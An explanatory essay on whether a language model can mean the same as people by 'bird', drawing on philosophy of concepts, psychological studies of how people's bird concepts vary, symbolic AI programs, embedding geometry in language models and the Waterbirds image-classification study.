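# Can an AI System Mean Something Different by "Bird"?

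## What is it to have a concept of "bird"?

A child, an ornithologist and a language model can each produce the sentence "There is a bird on the wire." A language model is a computer program that learns from enormous quantities of text to continue whatever text it receives. Unlike the child and the ornithologist, it has never encountered a bird. Whether "bird" means the same in all three cases is a question about concepts, which are what a thinker uses to think about kinds of things. Philosophers and psychologists argued about concepts long before machines could write, and most of the distinctions needed to discuss machines come from those arguments about people.

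A child, an ornithologist and a language model can all produce the sentence "There is a bird on the wire." If a starling is sitting on the wire, the sentence is true whichever of them produced it, provided "bird" refers to birds each time. The knowledge and experience behind the sentence are less alike. The child has thrown bread to ducks but doesn't know that birds are related to crocodiles. The ornithologist knows this and can probably name the species from the bird's outline. The model has a detailed record of which words appear with "bird".

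A child who makes up a story about a bird uses her ordinary concept of a bird, even though she isn't reporting on a real one. So although the child in the example is looking at a wire, and a model that produces a sample sentence isn't reporting on any wire, the absence of a bird on that one occasion is no evidence about the model's concept. It might be evidence if birds were absent on every occasion.

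### Word, concept, reference, conception

A word is a public symbol. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) gives the example of "dog", which lets a speaker bring to a listener's mind an animal that the listener never saw. Kennington also asks computer science students what "red" means. They know but can't say, because people learn "red" from red things and not from a definition. "Bird" is an in-between case. A dictionary can define it fairly well (a feathered animal that lays eggs), but hardly anyone learns it that way first.

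*Concepts* (Shea, 2024) describes a concept as a mental representation that refers to things in the world and that a thinker can recombine with others in deliberate thought. For a machine, "computational" can replace "mental". The reference of the concept "bird" is all birds, including those nobody has ever seen. The conception is the information, images and expectations that a thinker connects with the concept. In Shea's example, someone planning to hunt birds and someone planning to keep them as pets will call on different conceptions, though both may be using the same concept.

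Psychologists have often used "concept" for what Shea calls the conception, the body of information people use to sort things into kinds. They have proposed that it is a definition, a summary of typical features, a few remembered examples, or a small theory of why the features go together. None of these alone could fully explain how people sort things, even for a single subject. The philosopher Edouard Machery concluded that there are no concepts. Shea prefers to treat a concept as a single representation that gives access to a mixed store of information, from which people draw different items on different occasions.

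The choice of terms decides what counts as a mistake. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, considers a person who believes that snakes are slimy. This person may have the wrong concept of a snake, or the right concept and a false belief. Suppose a child calls a bat a bird. If her concept is just her conception, then it includes bats, and it is hard to say what she has got wrong. If her concept refers to birds, she has misapplied it, and it makes sense to correct her. The same choice comes up whenever a language model produces something false about birds.

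The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes two alternatives to the view that concepts are items inside a thinker. On one, a concept is an ability, such as being able to tell birds from other things and draw some conclusions about them. On the other, it is an abstract meaning that different thinkers can grasp. Christopher Peacocke, who holds the abstract view, thinks that the same concept can have different mental representations in different people. If he is right, the fact that a machine stores "bird" as a list of numbers and a person stores it in neurons isn't enough to show that their concepts differ.

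### Three ways in which concepts can vary

To say that two concepts differ is to say too little, because they can differ in content, in cognitive significance or in conception.

In the narrow sense used here, content is only reference. The child's concept and the ornithologist's have the same content if both refer to birds. Two thinkers' concepts can differ in content even if everything inside the thinkers is alike. Shea cites Hilary Putnam's example of two such thinkers, one in a world where the rivers contain H2O and one in a world where they contain a different substance, XYZ. Each has a representation for the stuff in the rivers, but the two representations refer to different substances. The example can be adapted to a planet whose feathered fliers share no ancestry with ours, where a thinker who made the sound "bird" would be referring to those animals.

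A concept's cognitive significance is how it presents its object to the thinker. George Orwell and Eric Blair were the same man, but "Orwell is Blair" can be informative in a way that "Orwell is Orwell" can't. By Peacocke's test, two concepts are distinct if replacing one with the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. By this test, *bird* and *living dinosaur* are distinct concepts because many people are surprised to learn that birds are living dinosaurs, even though biologists now take the two concepts to cover the same animals. The test depends on whether a single thinker could find the identity informative, so it is much less clear what it would take for a model's concept and a child's to match in cognitive significance.

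Conceptions vary most freely. The child's conception of birds may include ducks, bread and the clatter of wings, the ornithologist's may include moult and migration, and the model's may include whatever people happened to write about them. Conceptions can differ greatly while the content of the concept stays the same. In Tyler Burge's well-known example, someone who thinks that arthritis occurs in the muscles still refers to a disease of the joints, which is why a doctor can tell this person that the belief is false. Such cases allow for the view that a chatbot could share the content of human concepts by using human words, however odd its conception. Philosophers still dispute how odd a conception can get before the content is no longer shared.

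### What it takes to have a concept at all

Comparing what people and an AI system mean by "bird" assumes that both have a concept of bird. Theorists have proposed several conditions for having a concept, and they disagree about which are necessary.

The most basic requirement is that the thinker represents the kind, which takes more than reacting to birds. A motion sensor under the wire switches on a lamp when a bird lands, but also when a branch falls, and it doesn't have the function of detecting birds. On a widely held family of views, an inner state represents birds when its function is to carry information about birds, a function it gets from evolution, learning or design. Shea describes one leading version, on which a concept refers to a kind because dealing with that kind kept a certain pattern of behavior going. It is hard to say which function a language model's inner states have.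 They might track birds, or they might track only the word "bird", to predict the next word.

Recombination is the most precisely stated condition. Gareth Evans proposed it in 1982 as the generality constraint. If someone can think that *a* is *F*, where *a* is an individual and *F* a property, they must also have the conceptual resources to think that *a* is *G*, for every property *G* they have a conception of, and that *b* is *F*, for every other individual *b* they can think about. A child who can think *that bird is hungry* and *Grandma is asleep* must be able to think *that bird is asleep* and *Grandma is hungry*. With concepts of three individuals and four properties, she can think twelve such thoughts, and a concept of one more property adds three. Suppose a hen has a single fixed alarm state for a hawk overhead, and no part of that state can occur in any other. The alarm is useful,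 but by Evans's standard the hen has no concept of a hawk.

People may not fully meet the constraint. Clapp and Duhau point out in *Varieties of the generality constraint* that Evans required the predicate to suit the subject, so a person who can think that two is prime need not be able to think that Caesar is prime (or that a bird is). Evans also conceded that the constraint might be an ideal that actual thought only approximates. Clapp and Duhau show that anyone who relies on the constraint has to answer three questions: what counts as being *able* to have a thought, what counts as *having* it, and how many of the recombinations the thinker must manage. The constraint becomes implausible, perhaps incoherent, if all three answers are strict, and close to trivial if all three are lax.

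A language model can write "the bird is asleep" or "the bird is bankrupt" on request, so it has the concept "bird" if that only requires combining the word with others. But if having a thought means grasping what would make it true, fluently recombining words is little evidence of having the concept, and we still have to ask whether anything in the model represents birds.

Elisabeth Camp adds to Evans's requirements that the thinker must be able to form the thought without a particular stimulus to prompt it. Quilty-Dunn requires less, and defends the view that concepts are just representations of a certain sort, which in principle require no particular mental abilities. On this view, a creature could have a concept of birds and be able to do almost nothing with it.

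The child also uses the concept to reason, concluding from *that's a bird* that it will probably fly off if she runs at it. Shea distinguishes two ways a concept can support such reasoning. It may give access to a stored fact, such as that birds have feathers, or it may dispose the thinker to move directly from one thought to another, as from *x is a whale* to *x is a mammal*. As far as anyone can tell, a parrot that squawks "bird" whenever another bird lands reasons in neither way.

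Some philosophers identify a concept with its conceptual role, the part it plays in the thinker's inferences. This works well for "and". Anyone who infers "A" and "B" from "A and B", and infers "A and B" from the two separately, has the concept. There is no such short list of inferences for "bird". The list can't require inferring that a bird flies, because penguins don't. It can't require inferring that a bird hatched from an egg either, because a small child may think about birds for years before learning that they all do. So a theorist who wants to test a machine for the concept by its inferences has to say which inferences count, and there is no agreed answer even for people.

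### Language models and grounding

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, $P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$. After "The bird flew back to its", a good model gives "nest" a high probability and "invoice" a tiny one. Training compares each prediction with the token that actually follows and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of connections in the network, to make that token a little more probable next time. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had over 100 billion parameters. The training text runs to billions of words, mostly from the internet but also from book collections and encyclopedias, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*,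 explain that tokens which occur in similar contexts end up with vectors close together, so "sparrow" should lie near "finch".

Developers then usually train the model further. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes one common method, in which people compare the model's outputs, a second model learns from those comparisons to score outputs, and developers use the scores to adjust the first model. Many systems also learn from captioned pictures, so a model trained only on text is the simplest case but no longer the typical one.

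A model trained only on text never encounters a bird. This raises the worry that its word "bird" lacks grounding, which is a connection between a symbol and the thing it stands for that does not run only through other symbols. In 1990 Stevan Harnad illustrated this problem with a learner who knows no language and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads to more entries. The same problem would arise with an English dictionary, where "bird" leads to "feather" and "feather" leads back to "bird".

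Researchers also use "grounding" more loosely. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five senses, which come out for "bird" roughly like this:

- *Referential*: the representation hooks onto actual birds.
- *Sensorimotor*: it connects with representations of how birds look and sound, or of throwing bread to them.
- *Relational*: it connects with other words, such as "nest" and "animal".
- *Communicative*: two speakers make sure that they are talking about the same thing.
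- *Epistemic*: it connects with a store of facts about birds, such as a database.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the referential sense of grounding is the one that matters for meaning. They argue that a sensorimotor link connects one representation to another within a system, but does not explain how the sensory representation comes to be about birds. If they are right, giving a language model a camera would not automatically ground its word "bird".

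### Four questions

People who ask whether a machine "really" has our concept of a bird tend to run several questions together:

1. Does the machine's concept differ from a person's?
2. Is missing experience the cause?
3. Does the difference leave the machine's word without meaning?
4. Is it human chauvinism to say so? (Human chauvinism is denying a mind or understanding to something because it lacks human features that are not needed for it.)

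If the concepts do differ, the cause is still open, since the child and the ornithologist have different conceptions even though both have met birds. A model's conception might be odd because writers leave out what everybody knows, or because predicting tokens rewards different distinctions from those that matter for catching or feeding a bird. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) had language models derive concepts of thousands of everyday objects from verbal descriptions, and found that language prediction alone can give rise to human-like representations. Missing experience therefore has fewer differences to explain, though it may still explain those that remain.

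Even if missing experience is the cause, the word may still have meaning. An ornithologist who knows kiwis only from books has a thinner conception of them than a warden who handles them every week, but nobody thinks "kiwi" is meaningless when she uses it. The obvious objection is that she has encountered plenty of other birds, while a text-only model has encountered nothing. We need a theory of reference to decide whether the model's lack of experience is only a larger version of hers or means that its words fail to refer at all.

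Saying that an AI system's word "bird" has no meaning can be chauvinistic, depending on the reason. Someone who argues that meaning requires a connection to the world, and that the system has none, is applying a standard that people must also meet. But it is chauvinistic to claim that only a brain like ours can mean anything without explaining why meaning should depend on brains, even if the system's word turns out to have no meaning.

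## How much do people's own concepts of "bird" differ?

If a language model's concept of a bird differs from a person's, we need to know whether it differs more than people's concepts differ from each other. Psychologists have been measuring the differences between people since the 1970s, often using birds as the example. They have mostly measured differences in people's conceptions of birds, and much less often differences in which animals the word refers to.

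### Good and bad examples

On the "classical" view of concepts, as Smith and Medin (1981) set it out, a person's concept of a bird is a single summary description of the whole class, without separate entries for robins, chickens or a pet canary. In the usual version of this view, the description lists a set of features that all birds, and only birds, have. Anything with all of these features is a bird, to the same degree as any other bird.

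The psychologist Eleanor Rosch, in *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (1975), doubted that everyday categories work this way. She gave students lists of 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories, including "bird", and asked them to rate every member from 1 (a very good example of their idea of the category) to 7 (a very poor example, or not a member at all). She illustrated the task with dogs, explaining that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese is less so, whichever you would rather own.

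The 209 students whose forms Rosch analyzed found the task meaningful, and their average ratings were very stable. When she split the sample in half at random, the two halves' averages correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category, where 1 would be a perfect match. In a smaller 1973 study, with six members from each of eight categories, she had found that such ratings also predict how quickly people can confirm a sentence like "A robin is a bird." So the ratings reflect more than opinions people make up when asked.

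Uyeda and Mandler (1980), in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories*, repeated the task with students in San Diego, 50 of whom rated thirty birds. These are some of their results:

| Bird | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Dove | 2.04 | 1.29 |
| Robin | 2.16 | 1.39 |
| Sparrow | 2.16 | 1.42 |
| Eagle | 2.56 | 1.67 |
| Owl | 3.40 | 1.85 |
| Duck | 3.94 | 2.06 |
| Thrush | 4.20 | 2.08 |
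| Starling | 4.20 | 1.81 |
| Chicken | 4.32 | 2.06 |
| Vulture | 4.74 | 1.87 |

The standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread around the average. A value of 2 is large on a scale from 1 to 7, so some students must have considered a duck a good example of a bird and others a poor one. Rosch could still find high correlations because averaging over a hundred people mostly cancels out individual disagreements. Even the averages were less stable for birds than for most other categories. Uyeda and Mandler's ratings correlated with Rosch's at only 0.71 for birds, but above 0.9 for fruit, furniture and clothing.

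The robin and the thrush are the oddest pair in the table, because the American robin is a thrush. The students most likely knew the word "robin" well and "thrush" hardly at all, and can hardly have been comparing the two animals. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, notes that people normally give lower typicality ratings to unfamiliar things. The human ratings therefore partly reflect which birds these students had encountered or heard about.

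### Where the category ends

Two people can disagree about how typical a duck is and still agree that it is a bird. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty Princeton students to decide whether each of 540 items belonged to a category (is an apple a fruit?) and then to decide again in a second session. Another group rated how typical the items were. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't. They disagreed with one another, and often with their own earlier answers, about items of middling typicality, such as bookends. According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, they changed their minds about borderline items up to 22 percent of the time. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories are fuzzy sets, with no clear line between members and nonmembers.

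Hampton reanalyzed 482 of these items and found that 324 of them, about two thirds, got a "yes" from between 5 and 95 percent of the students. "Bird" was one of the tidier categories, and among its unclear cases, typicality predicted almost perfectly how willing the students were to call something a bird, with a correlation of 0.98. For "fish" it was 0.68, partly because whales, porpoises and seals seemed fairly typical of fish to people who knew that they aren't fish.

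Hampton also explains how a category can have a sharp boundary even if people think about it in terms of typical features. If the features nearly always occur together, there are few or no borderline cases, and a definition such as "feathered biped" will work. One person may identify birds by feathers and another by beaks or wings, but they will sort almost every living animal the same way, because animals with one of these features mostly have the others. Much of their agreement comes from the way these features occur together, so it doesn't require matching conceptions.

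People do disagree about invented cases in which an animal has some features of one kind and some of another. In an experiment by Lance Rips that Hampton discusses, participants considered a birdlike creature that hazardous chemicals had turned into something like an insect. They judged it more similar to an insect but more likely to be a bird. Hampton objects that they had to choose one classification, so they couldn't answer that the creature had changed from one kind into another. In an experiment of his own, participants considered the offspring of two zebras, which grew up on a special diet to look and behave like a horse. Only a third said that it was really a zebra. People who agree about actual zebras therefore disagree about whether parentage or appearance determines what kind of animal something is.

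### Hidden differences over penguins

Average ratings can't show whether people's conceptions fall into distinct types. Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to count the types in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023). They recruited 1,799 people online. Half answered questions about American politicians, and the other half about ten animals: finch, robin, chicken, eagle, ostrich, penguin, salmon, seal, dolphin and whale. Each person in the animal group was given one target, such as the penguin, and shown all 36 pairs of the other nine animals. For each pair, they chose the animal more similar to the target. Every question appeared twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88 percent of cases, so they weren't guessing.

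To find groups of people who answered alike, Marti and colleagues used a statistical method known as a Chinese restaurant process, which doesn't fix the number of groups in advance. Suppose the method has already sorted $n$ people, and cluster $i$ contains $x_i$ of them. Before it takes the next person's answers into account, the probabilities are

$$P(\text{joins cluster } i) = \frac{x_i}{n+\theta}, \qquad P(\text{starts a new cluster}) = \frac{\theta}{n+\theta}.$$

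The researchers set $\theta = 1$, so the fifty-first person begins with a 1 in 51 chance of starting a new cluster. That chance rises if the person's answers fit the existing clusters badly. The researchers assumed as much noise within a cluster as they had found within individuals, so two members of one cluster should agree about as often as a person agrees with herself. Ordinary inconsistency therefore shouldn't produce extra clusters.

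A sample will miss the rarer types, so they borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from those they have caught. In its basic form it is

$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2},$$

where $S_{\text{obs}}$ is the number of clusters observed among $n$ people, $f_1$ is the number of clusters with one member and $f_2$ the number with two. If 100 people fell into ten clusters, of which four had one member and two had two, the estimate would be about fourteen. Many one-person clusters suggest that a larger sample would turn up more. (Marti and colleagues used a version with a further correction.)

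The researchers had about a hundred people per animal and found between 5 and 13 clusters for each. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different variants. For the animals, the chance that two randomly chosen people share a variant ranged from about 14 to 70 percent. Celeste Kidd, the senior researcher, gave a lower figure for penguins, around 12 percent, in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*.

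A second experiment asked about features instead of similarity. A small group listed adjectives for the animals, and then 1,000 new participants answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features, such as whether a finch is smart. Most agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they split over whether seals are graceful. The answers about animals formed 6 to 11 clusters, close to the first result even though the task was quite different.

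People were largely unaware of these differences. In the first experiment, they also guessed how many people out of 100 would answer each question as they did. They guessed about two thirds across most of the range of true agreement, even when almost nobody agreed with them.

Marti and colleagues describe the clusters as variants of word meaning, but if meaning includes reference, their tasks can't support that claim. One person may judge a penguin to be more like a whale than an eagle because it swims, while another may choose the eagle because a penguin has feathers, yet both can know that a penguin is a bird. The feature results are also ambiguous, as the researchers acknowledge, because people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may differ over "graceful" rather than over seals. The experiments do show that conceptions of familiar animals vary a lot, and they probably underestimate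 the variation, since a few dozen comparisons can't reveal every difference.

Kidd suspects that the variation comes from experience. She told Scientific American that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, presumably because they haven't lifted one. Someone who has watched penguins waddle may think they're heavy, while someone who has studied anatomy may reason that birds have light skeletons. This is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure participants' experience.

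### Birdwatchers, students and Itza' Maya

A better test of the effect of experience is to compare people with different amounts of it. *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* (Atran, Medin and Ross, 2002) reviews a series of such comparisons by the authors' research group. For birds, the group compared American experts, American undergraduates and Itza' Maya, who live in the lowland forest of Guatemala and know its animals well. Participants sorted North and Central American birds into groups that belonged together, then judged how far a property of some birds would extend to others.

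The three groups sorted the birds in broadly similar ways. Across the researchers' studies of various animals and plants, people's sortings correlated with scientific classification at about 0.75 at the level of everyday kinds such as "robin" or "oak", and at about 0.5 when the comparison included broader groupings. But the groups also differed systematically. The American experts sorted birds more like the Itza' than like the American students.

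The groups differed more when they had to reason about birds. Only the students reasoned mostly as the standard psychological theories predicted, using how closely the birds were related in a classification. If a disease affected one species of duck, a student might expect it in other ducks because they are ducks. An Itza' informant would be more likely to ask which birds share the same water or food, and the American experts used both kinds of reasoning. Neither the Itza' nor the experts expected a disease in one species to affect species living in different ecological zones.

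Nationality can't explain this pattern, because the experts and the students were both American. Scientific education can't explain it either, because the experts had it and the Itza' didn't. But the experts and the Itza' had both paid long attention to living birds. Atran and colleagues found that students at Northwestern University, near Chicago, could mostly identify a bird only as a "bird", whereas the Itza' nearly always gave a more specific name. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* explains that researchers comparing the Itza' with students added American experts as a third group, and that differences within a culture were often more striking than differences between cultures.

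Contact with birds doesn't fully explain the differences. Americans and Itza' reasoned differently about songbirds, which play somewhat different roles in the two cultures. The comparison also can't separate contact from interest or study, since people who become bird experts tend to like birds and read about them. Still, it casts doubt on whether Rosch's ratings, which came from American students, describe how people in general think of birds. Medin and Atran report in *The Native Mind* that typicality effects found in students are absent or take a different form in other populations.

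In one case, people's concepts may differ even in which animals they cover. The Itza' put bats in the same broad class as birds. English speakers would correct a child who did that, because they let biologists settle such questions. Hampton, in his 2024 paper on natural concepts, gives this deference as the reason we count both penguins and ostriches as birds although they look so different from each other. An Itza' speaker has no obvious duty to defer to the same biologists. Perhaps the Itza' class is a different one that includes both birds and bats, and "bird" is a slightly inaccurate translation.

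### Talking about birds anyway

People with very different conceptions of birds manage to talk about them every day. If a neighbor mentions a bird in her yard, you will probably imagine something like a robin. If it was a turkey, you imagined the wrong animal, but you still learned that there was a bird in her yard, and you could have asked what kind. Most conversations don't depend on whether a penguin is more like a whale or an eagle, which may be why people so badly overestimate how many others share their view.

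People have no single conception of "bird" for a machine to match, so the machine's word isn't meaningless merely because its conception differs from ours. If such differences made a word meaningless, "penguin" would be meaningless between most pairs of people. Any comparison with a machine should also account for how much people differ and which people were studied. A model that rated the thrush as highly as the robin would disagree with the San Diego students, but a birdwatcher might agree with it.

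This comparison is limited because the human studies include people with more or less experience of birds, but nobody with none. The students, the experts and the Itza' all have human bodies and live around birds. Even people blind from birth can hear and touch birds. A Chicago student who can't tell a finch from a sparrow has still seen thousands of birds and probably eaten many.

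## What does an AI system have in place of a life among birds?

No AI system has eaten a chicken or thrown bread to a duck. What it has instead depends on how people built it. In the oldest kind of system, programmers typed in statements about birds. Newer systems learn from examples, which may be sentences, photographs or recordings, and the difference matters a great deal.

### Rules and links

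ZOOKEEPER is a toy program from a 1992 textbook by Patrick Winston. It identifies animals by applying rules, one of which runs roughly: if ?x flies and ?x lays eggs, then ?x is a bird. The "?x" is a blank for the name of an animal. If someone types in that Robbie flies and that Robbie lays eggs, the program matches these statements to the two conditions and adds a third statement, that Robbie is a bird. (By this rule a butterfly is a bird too.)

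*The problem statement of Cyc* (Yuret, 1997) lists questions that any five-year-old can answer but the program ZOOKEEPER can't, such as whether the animal touches the ground while it flies and where the eggs are before it lays them. ZOOKEEPER can't even infer that a bird lays eggs, because its rule only allows the inference from laying eggs to being a bird.

Yuret then disguises the words by moving each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "bird" becomes "oveq" and "flies" becomes "syvrf". The program would run as before. A person who had only the disguised rule could draw the same conclusions without knowing whether a thing that syvrf touches the ground. Yuret limits his claim to this small system. He says he isn't repeating the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument, which concludes that no program understands anything just by manipulating symbols. A programmer could add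 a rule that flying things are off the ground, and ZOOKEEPER would then answer the first question correctly, but it would need another rule for landing. Cyc, the project Yuret was writing about, tried to supply everyday knowledge of this sort on a huge scale.

In a semantic network, the statements join up. Rapaport (1987), in *A Computational Theory of Natural-Language Understanding*, describes one called SNePS, which takes in English sentences and stores their content as nodes with labeled links between them. One kind of link connects the node for a concept to an English word. Rapaport distinguishes the meaning that a user finds in a node from the node's meaning for the system, which is the whole pattern of nodes and links around it. His example is "bachelor", but "bird" would work the same way. After a few sentences, its meaning for the system might be this set of contexts:

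*…s have feathers; Tweety is a …; no bats are …s; …s lay eggs*

Each new sentence about birds can add to the set. Rapaport also proposed extracting a definition from the set by finding the statements from which the most others follow. "Birds have feathers" would suit a definition better than "Tweety is a bird", because it yields a conclusion about every bird that anyone mentions.

SNePS could answer Yuret's questions if someone had given it enough information about flying and eggs. But disguising the words would leave its pattern of links intact, just as it leaves ZOOKEEPER's rule intact. Rapaport accepts this. He argues that even a system with a camera would have to turn the camera's output into internal symbols, and that meaning, for the system, consists in how those symbols relate to its other symbols. Whether links between symbols are enough for meaning is a separate question, but people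 who had encountered birds typed in everything that either program contains about them.

### Vectors from text

Nobody types in the links of a language model. They come from training it to predict the next token. At the last step of a prediction, the model has turned the text so far, $x$, into a vector $\lambda(x)$. It also stores a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ it can produce. The probability of each token is

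$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y')\big)}.$$

The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so a token becomes probable when its vector points the same way as the vector for the text. Suppose the text is "On the nest, keeping two eggs warm, sat a" and the next word is "robin". Treating "robin" as one token, training adjusts its vector by a small step of size $\eta$:

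$$\gamma(\text{robin}) \leftarrow \gamma(\text{robin}) + \eta\,\big(1 - P(\text{robin}\mid x)\big)\,\lambda(x).$$

The vector for "robin" moves toward the vector for the text, and moves further if the model gave "robin" a low probability. The vectors of all the other tokens move slightly away. A similar sentence elsewhere in the training data ends in "penguin", and the vector for "penguin" moves in much the same direction. Billions of such steps bring the vectors for words like "sparrow" and "finch" close together.

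The table illustrates the result with invented numbers. It scores four words by how often they occur near each of four others, compared with chance. A score of 3 means eight times as often as chance, 2 means four times, 0 means exactly as often, and −1 means half as often.

| | egg | flies | fur | passengers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robin | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| penguin | 3 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| bat | −1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
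| aeroplane | −2 | 3 | −2 | 3 |

Each row is a crude embedding. To compare two rows, researchers often use cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It is the dot product divided by the two lengths. For robin and penguin:

$$\frac{(3)(3) + (2)(-1) + (0)(1) + (-1)(-1)}{\sqrt{9+4+0+1}\,\sqrt{9+1+1+1}} = \frac{8}{3.74 \times 3.46} \approx 0.62.$$

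The same sum gives 0.28 for robin and bat and −0.16 for robin and aeroplane. So the robin is closest to the penguin, although in this table the robin shares "flies" with the bat and the aeroplane. The example wrongly places the bat closer to the aeroplane (0.20) than to the penguin (−0.22), because with only four columns "flies" counts for too much.

Real embeddings use far more contexts. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) explain that word2vec, a widely used method for learning word vectors, approximately fills in such a table for a whole vocabulary and then compresses it. Their version keeps 2,048 numbers per word. The individual numbers no longer stand for anything as simple as "egg", but the vectors still summarize which words people use together.

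### How "bird" sits inside "animal"

Similarity alone can't express that every bird is an animal but not every animal is a bird. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) looked for this hierarchy in Gemma-2B, a small Google language model, in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They define a concept's representation by its effect on the output. A vector represents "animal" if adding it to $\lambda(x)$ makes animal words more probable without changing anything else, including the odds of a bird word against a mammal word. If those odds changed, the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and something narrower.

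Under this definition, all animal words must have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, and all other words must have a dot product of zero. Otherwise, adding the vector would favor some animals over others. The same holds for "bird", so in the ideal case "penguin" counts as a bird as much as "robin" does. This is closer to the classical view of concepts than to the ratings Rosch collected from students. Park and colleagues expected words in a real model to scatter around the ideal value.

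The other result concerns direction. Writing $\ell$ for the vector of a concept, Park and colleagues prove that

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0.$$

The "bird" vector is the "animal" vector plus a vector at right angles to it. In three dimensions, "animal" might be (2, 0, 0) and "bird" (2, 1, 0). The first number places birds among the animals, and the second separates them from other animals. A set of alternatives forms a shape with one alternative at each corner. For mammal, bird, reptile and fish, the shape is a tetrahedron.

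To test this, Park and colleagues took 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words under more general ones. They estimated a vector for each category from 70 percent of its words, then tested it on the remaining 30 percent. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the remaining words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the model's vectors among the words, the remaining words' scores fell to about 0.

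They also calculated the effect of adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the vector for a text. The odds of an animal word against a plant word rose about 170-fold on average, while the odds of a reptile word against a mammal word hardly changed on average. The odds for individual pairs of reptile and mammal words typically rose or fell by a factor of up to about three, so the separation holds well for the categories but only roughly for the words in them.

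Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that the right angles and solid shapes turn up nearly everywhere. They found the same geometry in nonsense categories of about a hundred random objects each, and in untrained vectors. "Joy" and "sadness" also came out at right angles, though one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. These results arise partly because random vectors with many entries are nearly always close to perpendicular. With 2,048 entries, as in Gemma-2B, the cosine between two of them typically differs from zero by only about 0.02. Park and colleagues also rescale the vectors before measuring them, which pushes them further toward right angles.

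The critics report in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* that Park's team then sent them results with much better shuffling controls. In the published version, the vectors for a category and its parent are still at right angles when they are estimated from separately chosen words, and shuffled vectors fail this test. Still, the test on words left out of the estimate is better evidence that the model represents birds as a group. A vector estimated from some bird words picks out other bird words, and no vector could do that for a hundred random objects, because they have nothing in common.

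Nava and Wyart explain the hierarchy by the fact that words close together in WordNet also tend to occur close together in text. In the curve they fitted, the score for how much more often than chance two words occur together is about 0.57 for words one step apart, like "bird" and "animal". It falls to 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", which are two steps apart, and to 0.01 for "bird" and "tree", which are four. From this pattern alone, Nava and Wyart derived vectors whose main directions first separate plants from animals and then birds from fish. They found the same order in word2vec and Gemma-2B, and their derived vectors also had approximately the 90-degree angles that Park and colleagues had reported. So the model needs no special mechanism for hierarchy, because people who write about birds mention animals more often than trees.

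These studies looked at single words at the end of the model's computation, and Nava and Wyart left out ambiguous words. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, and a model has to use the rest of the sentence to tell which. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) surveys research that includes work arguing that a concept in a language model is a pattern of relations that stays stable across contexts, rather than a fixed object. Even on that view, the pattern summarizes writing. The model has something like the SNePS node with its links, except that the links vary in strength and millions of people supplied them without meaning to.

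### Pictures of birds

An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of color values and scores each of its labels. People have labeled the training photographs, and training adjusts the network until the right labels score highest. Nothing in this procedure indicates which part of a photograph the label refers to.

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used a test called Waterbirds to show what can go wrong. They put photographed birds on new backgrounds and had a network sort the pictures into "waterbird" and "landbird". *Just Train Twice* (2021) gives the details. The waterbirds included gulls, puffins and mallards, and the backgrounds were either oceans and lakes or bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training pictures, 95 percent of the waterbirds appeared on water and 95 percent of the landbirds on land. Only 56 of the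 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land.

The network, a ResNet-50, which was a standard model at the time, learned to label every training picture correctly. On new pictures with the same mixture of backgrounds, it was right 97.3 percent of the time. Sagawa and colleagues then scored the four combinations of bird and background separately. On the worst combination, the network was right only 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

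When training was stopped early, the network scored 6.7 percent on the worst combination of bird and background. Guessing would have scored about 50 percent, so the network must have been following something that reliably pointed to the wrong answer. The obvious candidate is the background, which would mean that the network's class "waterbird" included the water as well as the bird.

The network could have done better with the same pictures. Sagawa and colleagues also trained it to reduce its errors on whichever combination it was currently handling worst, and with early stopping its lowest score rose to 86 percent. Ordinary training had rewarded it for a high average, and the background was usually enough for that. Birdwatchers use the background too, and will expect a gull rather than a woodpecker at the end of a pier. But they don't take a mallard for a landbird because it has walked into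 a wood. (Every picture in the test contained a bird, so the results don't suggest that the network would have taken an empty lake for one.)

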